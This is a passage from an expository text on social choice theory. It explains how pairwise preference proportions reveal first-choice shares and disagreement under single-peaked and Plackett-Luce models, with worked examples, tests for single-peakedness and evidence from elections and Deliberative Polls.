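In words, the first-choice share of x is the share of voters who prefer x to its right neighbour, minus the share who prefer its left neighbour to x. If x has no right neighbour, the first share is set to 1, and if it has no left neighbour, the second is set to 0. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove this formula for sets of every size.

The running totals also show which option beats every other in a majority vote. If p_lx is below one half and p_xr is above it, the median voter's favourite is x. A majority prefers x to r and therefore to everything beyond r, and the same holds on the left. This is the idea behind the median voter theorem in political science.

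To find the distribution of favourites among all m options, a surveyor needs only the m − 1 pairs of neighbours on the axis. For 41 options, that is 40 pairs out of 820.

Estimating first choices from pairs is less precise than asking for them directly. Suppose that 50% of voters prefer b to c and 20% prefer a to b, so that b's share is 30%. If a separate sample of 1,000 people answers each question, the standard error of b's share is about 2.0 percentage points, because it combines the errors in both proportions. If one sample of 1,000 people named their favourite instead, it would be 1.4 points. The loss of precision is a bigger problem on a long axis, where each option's share is small. The estimate of a small share can even be negative by chance, although a clearly negative estimate is evidence against the assumed axis.

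### A worked example

Consider a population whose preferences are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d:

| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| a-b-c-d | 20% |
| b-c-a-d | 30% |
| c-b-d-a | 30% |
| d-c-b-a | 20% |

A pairwise survey of these voters would give the following proportions.

| Pair | Share who prefer the option further left |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.2 |
| a and c | 0.2 |
| a and d | 0.5 |
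| b and c | 0.5 |
| b and d | 0.8 |
| c and d | 0.8 |

An analyst who has only this second table, and knows the axis, can calculate the first-choice shares among all four options:

- a: p_ab = 0.2
- b: p_bc − p_ab = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- c: p_cd − p_bc = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3
- d: 1 − p_cd = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

These match the rankings. Smaller sets work the same way, except that the neighbours change. If b is unavailable, c's left neighbour is a, so c's share among a, c and d is p_cd − p_ac = 0.6. This also matches the rankings, since voters with the ranking b-c-a-d or c-b-d-a would all choose c.

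For the rank variance of a, the formula from the previous section needs three variances and three covariances. The variances are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for b, 0.16 for c and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for d, which add up to 0.57. The covariances need the share of a in each set of three that contains it. Since a is always the leftmost option, its share is the proportion who prefer it to its nearest rival in the set:

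| Set | First-choice share of a | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | p_ab = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| a, b, d | p_ab = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| a, c, d | p_ac = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

The covariances add up to 0.36, and each counts twice, so the rank variance of a is 0.57 + 0.72 = 1.29.

We can check this against the rankings. Option a is first for 20% of voters, third for 30% and last for 50%. Its average position is 3.1 and its average squared position is 10.9, so the variance is 10.9 − 3.1² = 1.29.

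For an option at the end of the axis, such as a, the pairwise shares give the whole distribution of its position without further calculation. Anyone who prefers a to c also prefers a to d, so only b can be above a in that voter's ranking. The share of voters who rank a in their top two is therefore p_ac. The share who rank it first is p_ab, and the share who rank it in their top three is p_ad.

The same methods give the other measures for each option. Divisiveness here uses Borda scores with α = 0, so its maximum is 3.

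| Option | First-choice share | Average position | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.29 | 2.35 |
| b | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| c | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| d | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.29 | 2.35 |

The pairs of neighbours do not determine the last three columns. Suppose the voters who hold b-c-a-d switched to b-a-c-d, which is also single-peaked. The proportions for a and b, b and c, and c and d would stay the same, and so would everyone's favourite. But p_ac would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the rank variance of a from 1.29 to 1.56. A surveyor who wants to measure disagreement about individual options should therefore ask about every pair, even when the axis is known.

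The result for a also depends heavily on single-peakedness. Without it, the share of voters who rank a first among a, b and c could be anything up to the smaller of p_ab and p_ac. Single-peakedness fixes the share at that upper limit, here and in the other two sets. So 1.29 is the highest rank variance a could have in any population with these pairwise proportions.

### Whether two disagreements divide the same people

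In the population above, half the voters prefer b to c, and the same half prefer a to d. Everyone who prefers b to c holds either a-b-c-d or b-c-a-d, and both rankings put a above d. We call this the *aligned* population.

Now replace b-c-a-d with b-c-d-a, and c-b-d-a with c-b-a-d, to get a *crossed* population:

| Aligned population | Crossed population | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c-d | a-b-c-d | 20% |
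| b-c-a-d | b-c-d-a | 30% |
| c-b-d-a | c-b-a-d | 30% |
| d-c-b-a | d-c-b-a | 20% |

The crossed population is also single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. Its six pairwise proportions are the same as before, so the formula gives the same first-choice shares for every set. But three fifths of the voters who prefer b to c now prefer d to a.

Suppose the options are four tax rates, from low to high. In the aligned population, people who favour the second-lowest rate prefer the lowest rate to the highest, and people who favour the second-highest rate prefer the highest to the lowest. The population therefore divides into a low-tax half and a high-tax half. In the crossed population, these two groups of moderates have the reverse preferences between the lowest and highest rates, so the people within each half disagree about which of those two rates is better. Someone trying to build a coalition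 would want to know which population they were dealing with, but first-choice data can't distinguish the two.

Measures that compare whole rankings do differ between the two populations. The k-Kemeny polarisation index is 0.33 for the aligned population and 0.27 for the crossed one. Voters in both populations are on average 1.8 swaps away from a single representative ranking. Adding a second representative reduces this distance to 0.8 in the aligned population, but only to 1.0 in the crossed one.

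The pairs do narrow down the possibilities. With four options, they determine the shares of a-b-c-d, b-a-c-d, c-d-b-a and d-c-b-a exactly. For the other four rankings, they determine only the totals in this table:

| | Prefer a to d | Prefer d to a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b first, c second | b-c-a-d | b-c-d-a | 0.3 |
| c first, b second | c-b-a-d | c-b-d-a | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

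The pairwise shares don't determine the share of voters with the ranking b-c-a-d. It can be anything from 0, which gives the crossed population, to 0.3, which gives the aligned one. The share of voters who prefer both b to c and a to d must therefore be between 0.2 and 0.5. Without single-peakedness, it could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so an analyst who trusts the assumption can at least report the narrower range.

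More numbers are missing when there are more options, because the number of single-peaked rankings doubles with each new one.

| Options | Pairwise proportions | Free parameters in a single-peaked profile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 45 | 511 |

Asking about larger sets would not help, since under single-peakedness the pairs already determine all the first-choice shares.

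### Fishburn's result and single-crossing preferences

Economists call a probability distribution over rankings a *random utility model* when they use it to explain choice shares. Peter Fishburn's example, introduced earlier, consists of two such models with identical choices. Relabelling the options in his example gives the swap that turns the aligned population into the crossed one. Valkanova (2024), in *Revealed preference domains from random choice*, uses the relabelled version to show that two different models can produce identical choices even when both are single-peaked.

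She also proves that if a single-peaked population fits a complete set of first-choice shares, then every population that fits them is single-peaked on the same axis. The share of voters who rank b last among a, b and c is 1 − p_ba − p_bc + p_abc(b), which depends only on first-choice shares, so if it is zero in one population, it is zero in every population with the same shares. Complete first-choice data can therefore establish that preferences are single-peaked on a given axis, even when they don't determine which single-peaked rankings people hold. Pairs alone cannot establish this, because the formula includes a share from a set of three.

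One way to recover the whole profile is to also assume that preferences are *single-crossing* on an axis. This means the voters can stand in a line such that, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers the option further left stands before everyone who prefers the option further right. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu proved in *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (2017) that at most one single-crossing profile fits a complete set of first-choice shares. Lin lists single-crossing among several restrictions that make the profile unique.

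The aligned population is single-crossing because, with its voters lined up in the order a-b-c-d, b-c-a-d, c-b-d-a, d-c-b-a, each pair of options changes order exactly once along the line. The crossed population is not single-crossing because its voters give all four possible combinations of answers to "b or c?" and "a or d?". In a single-crossing population, each question divides the line of voters at no more than one point, and two points divide a line into at most three groups, so at most three combinations can occur.

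If preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, the pairs are enough to reconstruct the profile. The voters can be spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, starting with those who favour options on the left. If x is further left than y, the voters who prefer x to y are those before the point p_xy. In the example, the six proportions give dividing points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A voter between 0.2 and 0.5 is past the points for the pairs a, b and a, c, but before all the others. That voter prefers b and c to a, and otherwise prefers the option further left, so their ranking is b-c-a-d. Repeating this for the other three segments gives the aligned population exactly.

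The method would give the same answer if the true population were crossed. It produces a valid set of rankings from the pairwise proportions of any single-peaked population, because p_ab ≤ p_ac ≤ p_bc prevents contradictions within each set of three options. First-choice data from a single-peaked population can therefore never show that the single-crossing assumption is false. An analyst who uses single-crossing to decide whether disagreements are aligned has also largely assumed that they are. For any two pairs of options, the assumption makes one of the two groups who prefer the left option contain the other, which is the greatest overlap that the proportions allow.

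The assumption is reasonable in some settings. Suppose each option has a numerical position and every voter ranks the options by their distance from a personal ideal point. A voter then prefers b to c if their ideal point is left of the midpoint between b and c, and a to d if it is left of the midpoint between a and d. The ranking b-c-d-a can occur only if the midpoint between a and d is further left than the midpoint between b and c, while c-b-a-d requires the opposite. The two rankings therefore cannot both occur, and the population is single-crossing when voters are ordered by their ideal points. This model might describe preferences over budgets quite well. It would be harder to defend if some voters minded overspending much more than underspending and others the reverse, since they could then differ over a and d for reasons unrelated to their ideal points.

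*Binary single-crossing random utility models* (Petri, 2023) characterises the pairwise choice data that single-crossing populations can produce and derives a corresponding result for single-peaked populations.

### Asking each voter for more

Linking each voter's answers across questions can resolve the ambiguity without the single-crossing assumption. With four options, it would be enough to ask a sample of voters both "b or c?" and "a or d?" and count those who answer b and a. This count is the one missing number needed to recover the profile. For choices in general, Lin cites a 2026 result by Dutta and colleagues that a richer kind of data, which they call random binary choice paths, uniquely identifies the distribution of preferences.

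A surveyor could also find out each voter's complete ranking, and a known axis makes this much less work. Conitzer gives a two-stage procedure. The surveyor first finds the voter's favourite by asking which of two neighbouring options near the middle of the axis the voter prefers. The answer shows which side the favourite is on, and the surveyor repeats the question within that half until one option remains. The surveyor then works outwards from the favourite. The second choice must be next to it, on the left or the right, and one question settles which. The third choice must be next to the stretch formed by the first two, and so on. Once the stretch reaches one end of the axis, the rest of the ranking follows without further questions.

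In the first stage, a voter whose ranking is b-c-a-d compares b with c, then a with b, which identifies b as the favourite. In the second stage, the voter compares a with c, then a with d. These four answers give the full ranking.

Conitzer proves that m options require at most m − 2 + log₂ m comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up. This bound grows roughly in proportion to m, whereas sorting with no known structure requires a number of comparisons proportional to m log m.

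| Options | Most comparisons needed with a known axis | Fewest that can guarantee a full ranking without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 20 | 23 | 62 |

No procedure could do much better. There are 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings, and each answer can at best halve the number still possible, so some voters must answer at least m − 1 questions.

The procedure asks fewer questions because it skips those whose answers follow from single-peakedness, so it cannot detect when a voter's preferences are not single-peaked. A voter whose true ranking is b-d-a-c would answer that they prefer b to c, b to a, and a to c. The procedure would then stop and record b-a-c-d. Asking a few of the skipped questions, such as "c or d?" here, would reveal the error.

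Conitzer shows that when the axis is unknown, another voter's complete ranking can take its place, with at most 4m − 6 comparisons for m options. This guarantee is useful only for long lists. With ten options the limit is 34, more than ordinary sorting needs. It falls below the minimum for unrestricted rankings only when there are at least 36 options.

The number of comparisons needed falls most when the options have known numerical positions and voters rank them by distance from their ideal point. Each answer shows which side of the midpoint between the two options the voter's ideal point is on. Ten options have at most 45 different midpoints, which divide the scale into at most 46 intervals. Six well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the interval containing the voter's ideal point, which determines their entire ranking.

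## Testing from pairwise data whether preferences are single-peaked

The neighbour-difference formula can give badly wrong first-choice shares if preferences are not single-peaked on the assumed axis. A table of pairwise proportions can show that this assumption is false, and analysts can often use it to find an unknown axis. The table can rarely prove that preferences are single-peaked, and with only three options it barely tests the assumption.

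### The condition on sets of three

Take any three options i, j and k that appear on the axis in that order. If preferences are single-peaked, then:

p_ij ≤ p_ik and p_kj ≤ p_ki

These are the inequalities from the previous section, written from each end of the axis. They hold because no voter ranks the middle option last.

Dridi proved the converse in a 1994 paper in French. If every set of three satisfies both inequalities, some population with single-peaked preferences on that axis produces exactly this table. *Single-peakedness Based on the Net Preference Matrix* (Spanjaard and Weng, 2016) gives an equivalent condition, and *Testing a Mixture Model of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Smeulders, 2018) gives a proof in English. The result also applies to one person who answers each question many times, if their ranking varies between occasions.

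To check the condition, the analyst writes the table with its rows and columns in axis order. Above the diagonal, the numbers must never fall from left to right or from top to bottom. The analyst only needs to compare each of these numbers with the one to its right and the one below it, so ten options need 72 comparisons instead of the 240 in the full list of inequalities.

Spanjaard and Weng give an example with five voters. With the options relabelled, the voters' rankings are a-b-c-d, a-c-b-d, b-c-a-d, c-d-b-a and d-b-a-c. The table shows the share of voters who prefer the row option to the column option.

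| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | | | 0.8 |

No number falls along a row or down a column, so the table passes for the axis a, b, c, d.

We can prove that passing the test is sufficient by building a population that matches the table, using the method that reconstructed the single-crossing profile in the previous section. For any option i to the left of j, a voter at point t on the line from 0 to 1 ranks i above j if p_ij is at least t. If j lies between i and a third option k, then p_ik is also at least t, so that voter ranks i above k too. Likewise, a voter who ranks k above j also ranks k above i. No voter can therefore rank j below both i and k, so every voter's ranking is single-peaked.

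For the table above, the method gives:

| Points on the line | Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | a-b-c-d | 40% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | b-a-c-d | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | c-d-b-a | 20% |
| Above 0.8 | d-c-b-a | 20% |

This population is single-peaked, but the five original voters are not single-peaked on any axis. Each of the options a, c and d is ranked last by at least one of them, and single-peaked voters can rank only the two options at the ends of the axis last. The two populations have the same pairwise table, so no test on pairs could tell them apart.

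### Finding the axis

If preferences are single-peaked on some unknown axis, the pairwise proportions usually identify it. Ouaguenouni and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that an analyst must know the axis in advance to use single-peakedness, and that analysts rarely do.

Spanjaard and Weng's method relies on the fact that an option's share never falls as its rival moves further away on the same side. So if we take an option and all the rivals against which it scores no more than some cut-off, they must form an unbroken stretch of the axis. In the example:

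- Option a scores 0.4 against b and 0.6 against the others, so a and b are neighbours.
- Option c scores 0.4 against a and b, and 0.8 against d, so a, b and c form a stretch.
- Option d scores 0.2 against c and 0.4 against the others, so c and d are neighbours.
- Option b scores 0.6 against everything, which tells us nothing.

So d is at one end, c is next to it, and a and b follow in either order. A standard algorithm finds all the orders that meet requirements like these. The whole procedure takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of options.

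Smeulders gives a faster algorithm, which takes time proportional to the square. Leaving aside ties, it works as follows:

1. Find the option that wins all its majority contests. If none exists, no axis can pass.
2. Find the option with the heaviest single defeat. It must be at one end of the axis.
3. Compare the end option's score against each other option with its score against the majority winner. If the score is lower, the other option is on the same side of the winner as the end option. If it is higher, the other option is on the far side.
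4. Order the options on each side by their number of majority wins, with the most successful nearest the winner.
5. Check the inequalities for the resulting axis. The algorithm produces an axis even when none is valid, but if this one fails, all the others fail too.

In the example, b is the majority winner, and d has the heaviest defeat, 0.8 to 0.2. Since d scores less against c than against b, c is on d's side of b. But d scores 0.4 against both a and b, so this comparison does not show which side a is on.

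Ties like this one can leave several valid axes. Two axes that are not mirror images can both pass only if some inequalities hold with equality. In a set of three, this happens when one option scores the same against both of the others, so the table doesn't show which of them is nearer to it. Smeulders works through a ten-option example whose many ties leave four valid axes out of 1,814,400. If every pair splits evenly, all axes pass.

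Tied axes can give very different first-choice shares. In the example, the axis a, b, c, d gives 0.4 for a and 0.2 for b, while the axis b, a, c, d gives 0 for a and 0.6 for b. An analyst needs other information to choose between them, such as knowing that the options are amounts of money.

A valid axis is also only an order, and it need not mean anything. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, distinguish a purely geometric order from an issue that people would recognise, such as cost against environmental protection. If nobody who knows the subject can interpret the order the algorithm finds, the analyst should be more suspicious of it.

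### What passing the test shows

Smeulders estimated how restrictive the condition is by drawing every proportion at random between 0 and 1 and counting the tables that passed.

| Options | Some population of rankings could produce the table | Passes for some axis | Passes for one given axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 3.35% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |

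With three options, a table passes for a given axis when three random numbers fall in one particular order, which has a probability of 1/6. There are three axes, so half of all tables pass for one of them. The last entry in the table, 1 in 302,400, comes from an exact count. Smeulders's random draws gave 0.0007%, but so few tables pass that the estimate is imprecise.

Smeulders concludes that there is little risk of a false positive. This is reasonable if the alternative is a table of random numbers, but tables from real populations aren't random. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. Then the table fails only if p_ac is lower than both p_ab and p_bc. We would normally expect p_ac to be the highest of the three, because a is the most popular option and c the least, and any such table passes.

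Every Plackett-Luce population with three options passes the test. With four or more options, the test distinguishes the two models. A Plackett-Luce table satisfies the inequalities only if the middle option in every set of three is at least as strong as the other two. On an axis of four, each inner option is the middle of a set that contains the other, so the two must be equally strong. The table therefore fails whenever all the strengths are different.

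The test also cannot detect voters who rank the options uniformly at random. Adding them to a single-peaked population moves every proportion towards one half but keeps the proportions in the same order, so the table still passes. This holds even if they make up nine tenths of the voters.

Smeulders gives a smaller example of a false positive, in which 40% of voters rank the options a-c-b, 40% b-c-a and 20% b-a-c. Each option is last for some voters, so preferences are not single-peaked on any axis. The pairwise proportions are p_ab = 0.4, p_ac = 0.6 and p_bc = 0.6, yet two of the three possible axes pass the pairwise test.

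| | First-choice share of a | First-choice share of b | First-choice share of c | Voters whose rankings fit the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Axis a, b, c (passes) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Axis b, a, c (passes) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Axis a, c, b (fails) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 80% |

Both axes that pass give c a first-choice share of 40%, although nobody ranks it first. The errors carry over to measures of disagreement. The least contested option is c, with a rank variance of 0.16, but an analyst who used the axis a, b, c would conclude that it was b, and one who used b, a, c would conclude that it was a.

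The axis that fails the test fits more voters than any other, and its largest error is half that of the others. The test searches for an axis that could explain the whole table, which may not be the axis most people have in mind.

Asking people to choose from all three options would reveal the problem, because nobody would choose c. Valkanova uses a more general check, which Apesteguia and colleagues call *strong centrality*. In any set of three, removing the option at one end must not change the share who choose the option at the other end. On the axis a, b, c, that means c should have the same share whether people choose from all three or only between b and c. Here, its share is 0% when they choose from all three and 40% when they choose between b and c.

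### Allowing for sampling error

The inequalities apply to the true proportions in a population. They also hold in a sample of any size if everyone in it answers every question according to a single-peaked ranking. But surveys often ask different people about different pairs, and then data from a single-peaked population can violate the inequalities by chance.

The worked example in the previous section illustrates the problem with preferences that are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, where p_ab and p_ac both equal 0.2 and p_bd and p_cd both equal 0.8. The axis passes only if the estimated p_ab is no higher than the estimated p_ac, and the estimated p_bd is no higher than the estimated p_cd. If a separate large sample answers each question, each condition holds with a probability of about one half. The true axis therefore passes in only about a quarter of surveys, and increasing the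 sample size does not help. In another quarter, the axis a, c, b, d passes instead, and in the remaining half no axis passes.

Sampling error can also hide a tie. In Smeulders's three-option population, with separate large samples of equal size, only the axis a, b, c would pass in about half of surveys, and only b, a, c in about a sixth. No axis would pass in the remaining third. A surveyor who found a single valid axis might not realise that another had nearly passed.

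The size of each violation therefore matters. If 1,000 people answer each question and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the difference between two proportions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a violation of two points is weak evidence against single-peakedness and one of ten points is strong evidence. A test of ten options needs 72 comparisons, and one or two of them could show a violation of more than two standard errors by chance if most of the proportions were nearly tied.

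An analyst can test all the violations together instead of judging them one by one. For a given axis, Spanjaard and Weng use linear programming to find the smallest total change that would make the table pass. They use this total to choose a promising axis, but it could also serve as a test statistic. The analyst could simulate surveys from the adjusted table, with as many answers for each pair as in the real survey, and see how often sampling error alone produces a total as large as the real one.

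### Testing complete and partial rankings

Complete rankings allow a much stronger test, because the analyst can check each voter directly. The options ranked last show the ends of the axis, and removing them and repeating the step narrows down the order of the rest. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (Fitzsimmons and Lackner, 2020) reports that a computer can determine whether the rankings are single-peaked in time proportional to the size of the data.

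*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) shows by example that two voters can be enough to rule out every axis. From best to worst, one voter ranks the alternatives a-d-b-c and the other ranks them c-d-b-a. Each voter's last choice must be at an end of the axis, so a and c are the ends. Each voter's top two must be neighbours, so d must be next to both a and c, which leaves no place for b between them.

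Pairwise answers linked to individual voters usually give only part of each voter's ranking. Fitzsimmons and Lackner call such data *possibly single-peaked* if the gaps can be filled in so that every ranking fits the same axis. This is easy to check when the axis is known. They prove that the problem is NP-complete when the axis is unknown, even if one voter has given a complete ranking, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also give fast methods for rankings with ties, which include ballots where people rank only their top few options.

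For a short list, the analyst can check every axis. Eight options have 20,160 possible axes, not counting mirror images. A bigger problem is that the test weakens as people answer fewer questions. If each person has compared only one pair, the data pass the test on every axis, because any single answer fits some single-peaked ranking. The inequalities for the aggregated table are then more informative.

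### Preferences that are nearly single-peaked

Smeulders notes that large populations are seldom perfectly single-peaked. Even when the options have a natural order, some people judge them by other criteria. A common measure of how close a population comes is the largest share of voters whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same axis. List and colleagues call this *proximity to single-peakedness*.

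The measure has a high minimum when there are few options. Each ranking fits 2^(m − 1) of the m! possible left-to-right orders of m options. On average, an order therefore fits that fraction of the voters, and the best order fits at least as many. The minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. A score of 70% would suggest a great deal of structure with five options but little with three, where a population spread evenly over all rankings scores 67%.

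Political scientists became interested in the measure because of majority cycles. *Partial Single-Peakedness* (1986) describes Niemi's 1969 simulations, in which a larger share of single-peaked preferences made a consistent majority ordering more likely. This result does not mean that the first-choice shares are accurate.

The error in each calculated share is at most the proportion of voters who do not fit the axis, because the neighbour-difference formula is correct for every voter who fits and miscounts any other voter by at most one. If 5% of voters do not fit, each share is within 5 percentage points of the truth. In Smeulders's three-option population, the largest errors reach this limit: 0.4 for the axes that fit 60% of voters and 0.2 for the axis that fits 80%.

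Pairwise data can show that some voters do not fit an axis, but not how many do. Suppose j lies between i and k on the axis. If p_ij exceeds p_ik, at least a fraction p_ij − p_ik of voters must prefer k to i and i to j. They therefore rank j last, which no voter who fits the axis does. For the axis a, c, b in the example, p_ac exceeds p_ab by 0.2, and 20% of voters do rank c last.

Smeulders suggests a more complete test, which checks whether the table could come from a population in which at most a given fraction of voters are not single-peaked on the axis. This is practical for short lists, but he expects it to be difficult for long ones. It would also give only the minimum fraction. For the axis a, b, c, that minimum is zero, while the true fraction is 40%.

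Another approach is to replace the line with a more flexible network of options. In *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020) look for the simplest network that fits every voter's ranking. A ranking fits if each option after the voter's favourite is directly connected to at least one option the voter ranks higher. A fully connected network fits any population, so a fit is informative only if the network has few connections.

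Even a network without loops can allow too many rankings for pairwise data to recover first choices. Suppose option c is connected to a, b and d, which have no other connections. Everyone could then rank c first and the other three in any order, and the pairwise proportions would not show whether voters were split into two camps over a, b and d or had scattered preferences.

### How often real preferences are single-peaked

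Elections with long ballots provide little evidence that preferences are single-peaked. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) studied the 2002 Irish general election. Spanjaard and Weng report that the best single axis in that study fitted the preferences of 2.9% of voters in Dublin West and 0.4% in Dublin North. Placing the candidates on two axes raised these figures to 65.7% and 47.3%.

Spanjaard and Weng tested whether pairwise tables would fit single-peakedness better than the individual rankings did. They used ballots that ranked every candidate, from three Irish constituencies in 2002 and 21 wards in the 2007 Glasgow council election. None of the 24 tables passed the test for single-peakedness on any axis. Within each table, the same voters had compared every pair, so the failures can't be explained by different samples of voters judging different pairs.

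They then looked for the largest group of voters whose combined table would pass. This group contained between 25% and 47% of voters in the 17 Glasgow wards where the computation finished, about 50% in Meath and 56% in Dublin North. These groups are much larger than the ones Sui and colleagues found, but their members need not have single-peaked preferences, because voters who deviate from the axis in opposite ways can cancel each other out in the table, as in the five-voter example.

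A table that fails can still contain information about the order of the options. Spanjaard and Weng scored each axis by the number of inequalities the table satisfied, minus the number it violated. They compared the best-scoring axes with left-right orders based on Wikipedia's descriptions of the parties. In Meath, one of the Wikipedia orders had the highest score of all 181,440 possible axes. In 13 of the 21 Glasgow wards, a Wikipedia order scored so well that the same number of randomly chosen axes would have matched it less than 5% of the time. The Wikipedia orders did no better than chance in the two Dublin constituencies.

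Many of these voters therefore probably had something like a left-right spectrum in mind, but too few followed it consistently for the neighbour-difference formula to be safe. Most of the ballots had eight or more candidates, and some parties had several candidates in the same district. A voter may order two members of the same party by how well known they are locally, and one such choice can be enough to break single-peakedness. These results are therefore weaker evidence about a survey on five possible tax rates.

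List and colleagues studied policy questions in Deliberative Polls. Organisers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then interview them again. Preferences were closer to single-peaked after the discussions. The change was greater for less prominent issues, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, judging by what they knew at the end.

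List and colleagues use energy policy to explain how this could happen. Participants might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They could then see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, which orders the options from coal to gas to wind. People might instead copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which would bring preferences closer to single-peaked without people thinking much about the options. The link with knowledge suggests that copying is not the whole explanation.

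The participants did not generally come to agree more about which policy was best, so greater consensus cannot explain the result. A surveyor can therefore assume single-peakedness more safely when people have already discussed the subject, even if they remain just as divided.

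## Recovering the whole distribution of rankings from pairs under Plackett-Luce

Single-peakedness makes sense only when people can place the options on a line. Residents comparing ideas for a park, or academics comparing journals, may have no such line in mind. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives each option a number, its strength. If the model holds, the pairwise proportions determine the share of voters who hold each possible ranking. They cannot do this for single-peaked preferences with four or more options.

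### How the model builds a ranking

Each voter's ranking is a series of draws, in which every remaining option's chance is proportional to its strength.

Suppose a, b and c have strengths 6, 3 and 1. The total is 10, so a comes first with probability 6/10. If it does, b and c remain, with total strength 4, so b comes second with probability 3/4. The ranking a-b-c therefore has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45.

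| Ranking | Calculation | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | 6/10 × 3/4 | 45.0% |
| a-c-b | 6/10 × 1/4 | 15.0% |
| b-a-c | 3/10 × 6/7 | 25.7% |
| b-c-a | 3/10 × 1/7 | 4.3% |
| c-a-b | 1/10 × 6/9 | 6.7% |
| c-b-a | 1/10 × 3/9 | 3.3% |

Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same table, because only the ratios matter. Every voter's ranking is a separate draw from the distribution these strengths define. Voters can disagree a great deal, but the population contains no groups with different strengths. Modeling such groups would require a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models.

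The version for pairs is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. According to *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004), the model was extended to rankings of three options in 1960, and the statistician Robin Plackett extended it to longer rankings. *The Analysis of Permutations* (Plackett, 1975) defines probability distributions over the r! rankings of r objects, with up to r! − 1 parameters, and applies them to election data. The version with one strength per option is now named after Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce.

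### First choices and Luce's axiom

To find which option a voter would choose from a set S, we can go through the model's draws in order and ignore every option outside S. When a draw first lands in S, all the options in S are still available, so the chance that it lands on a is a's share of their total strength. It makes no difference how many outside options came earlier. Therefore:

p_S(a) = v_a / (sum of v_x over all x in S)

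If options a, b and c have strengths 6, 3 and 1, their first-choice shares among all three are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, p_ab = v_a / (v_a + v_b), so the pairwise proportions are p_ab = 6/9 = 2/3, p_bc = 3/4 and p_ac = 6/7.

Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about choice, now called *Luce's choice axiom*. Let A be a smaller set inside a larger set B, and let a be an option in A. The axiom requires that:

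p_B(a) = p_A(a) × (share who choose any member of A from B)

In the example, 90% of voters choose a or b from the full set, and 2/3 choose a when only a and b are available. The product, 0.6, is the share who choose a from the full set. Whether or not c is available, a has twice b's share. If c is withdrawn, its supporters therefore divide between a and b two to one, as the shares of the rankings c-a-b and c-b-a show.

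If B contains all the options, dividing both sides of the axiom by the last term gives Luce's formula, with the first-choice shares in B as the strengths. So for any population that satisfies the axiom, one set of strengths gives the first-choice shares in every set of options.

It may still not be a Plackett-Luce population. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, list a second condition: each place in the ranking comes from a fresh draw among the remaining options. In a uniform population over a, b, c and d, each of the 24 rankings is equally common. If all the a-b-d-c voters switch to a-b-c-d, and all the b-a-c-d voters switch to b-a-d-c, every first-choice share stays the same, for the reason Fishburn's example illustrated earlier. The new population therefore still satisfies Luce's axiom with equal strengths. But two rankings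 have disappeared, and under Plackett-Luce every ranking has a positive probability.

Luce's axiom is therefore enough for rank variance, divisiveness and other measures that depend only on first-choice shares. The k-Kemeny measures compare whole rankings, so they require the full Plackett-Luce model.

### The same model as random values

Equivalently, each voter gives each option a numerical value and ranks the options from the highest value to the lowest. The value of a is ln v_a, which is common to all voters, plus a random amount that reflects the individual voter's taste. The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model if these random amounts are independent and have the same Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an amount below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

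We can see why by imagining a race, a construction that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses in a study of language-model training. Each option finishes at a random time, and while it is still running, its chance of finishing in the next instant is proportional to its strength. The probability that a finishes next is therefore a's share of the total strength still in the race, as in the draws above. The probability that a is still running at time t is exp(−v_a t). Minus the logarithm of a's finishing time is therefore below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − ln v_a))), which is a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln v_a. Earlier finishing times become higher values, so both descriptions give the same rankings.

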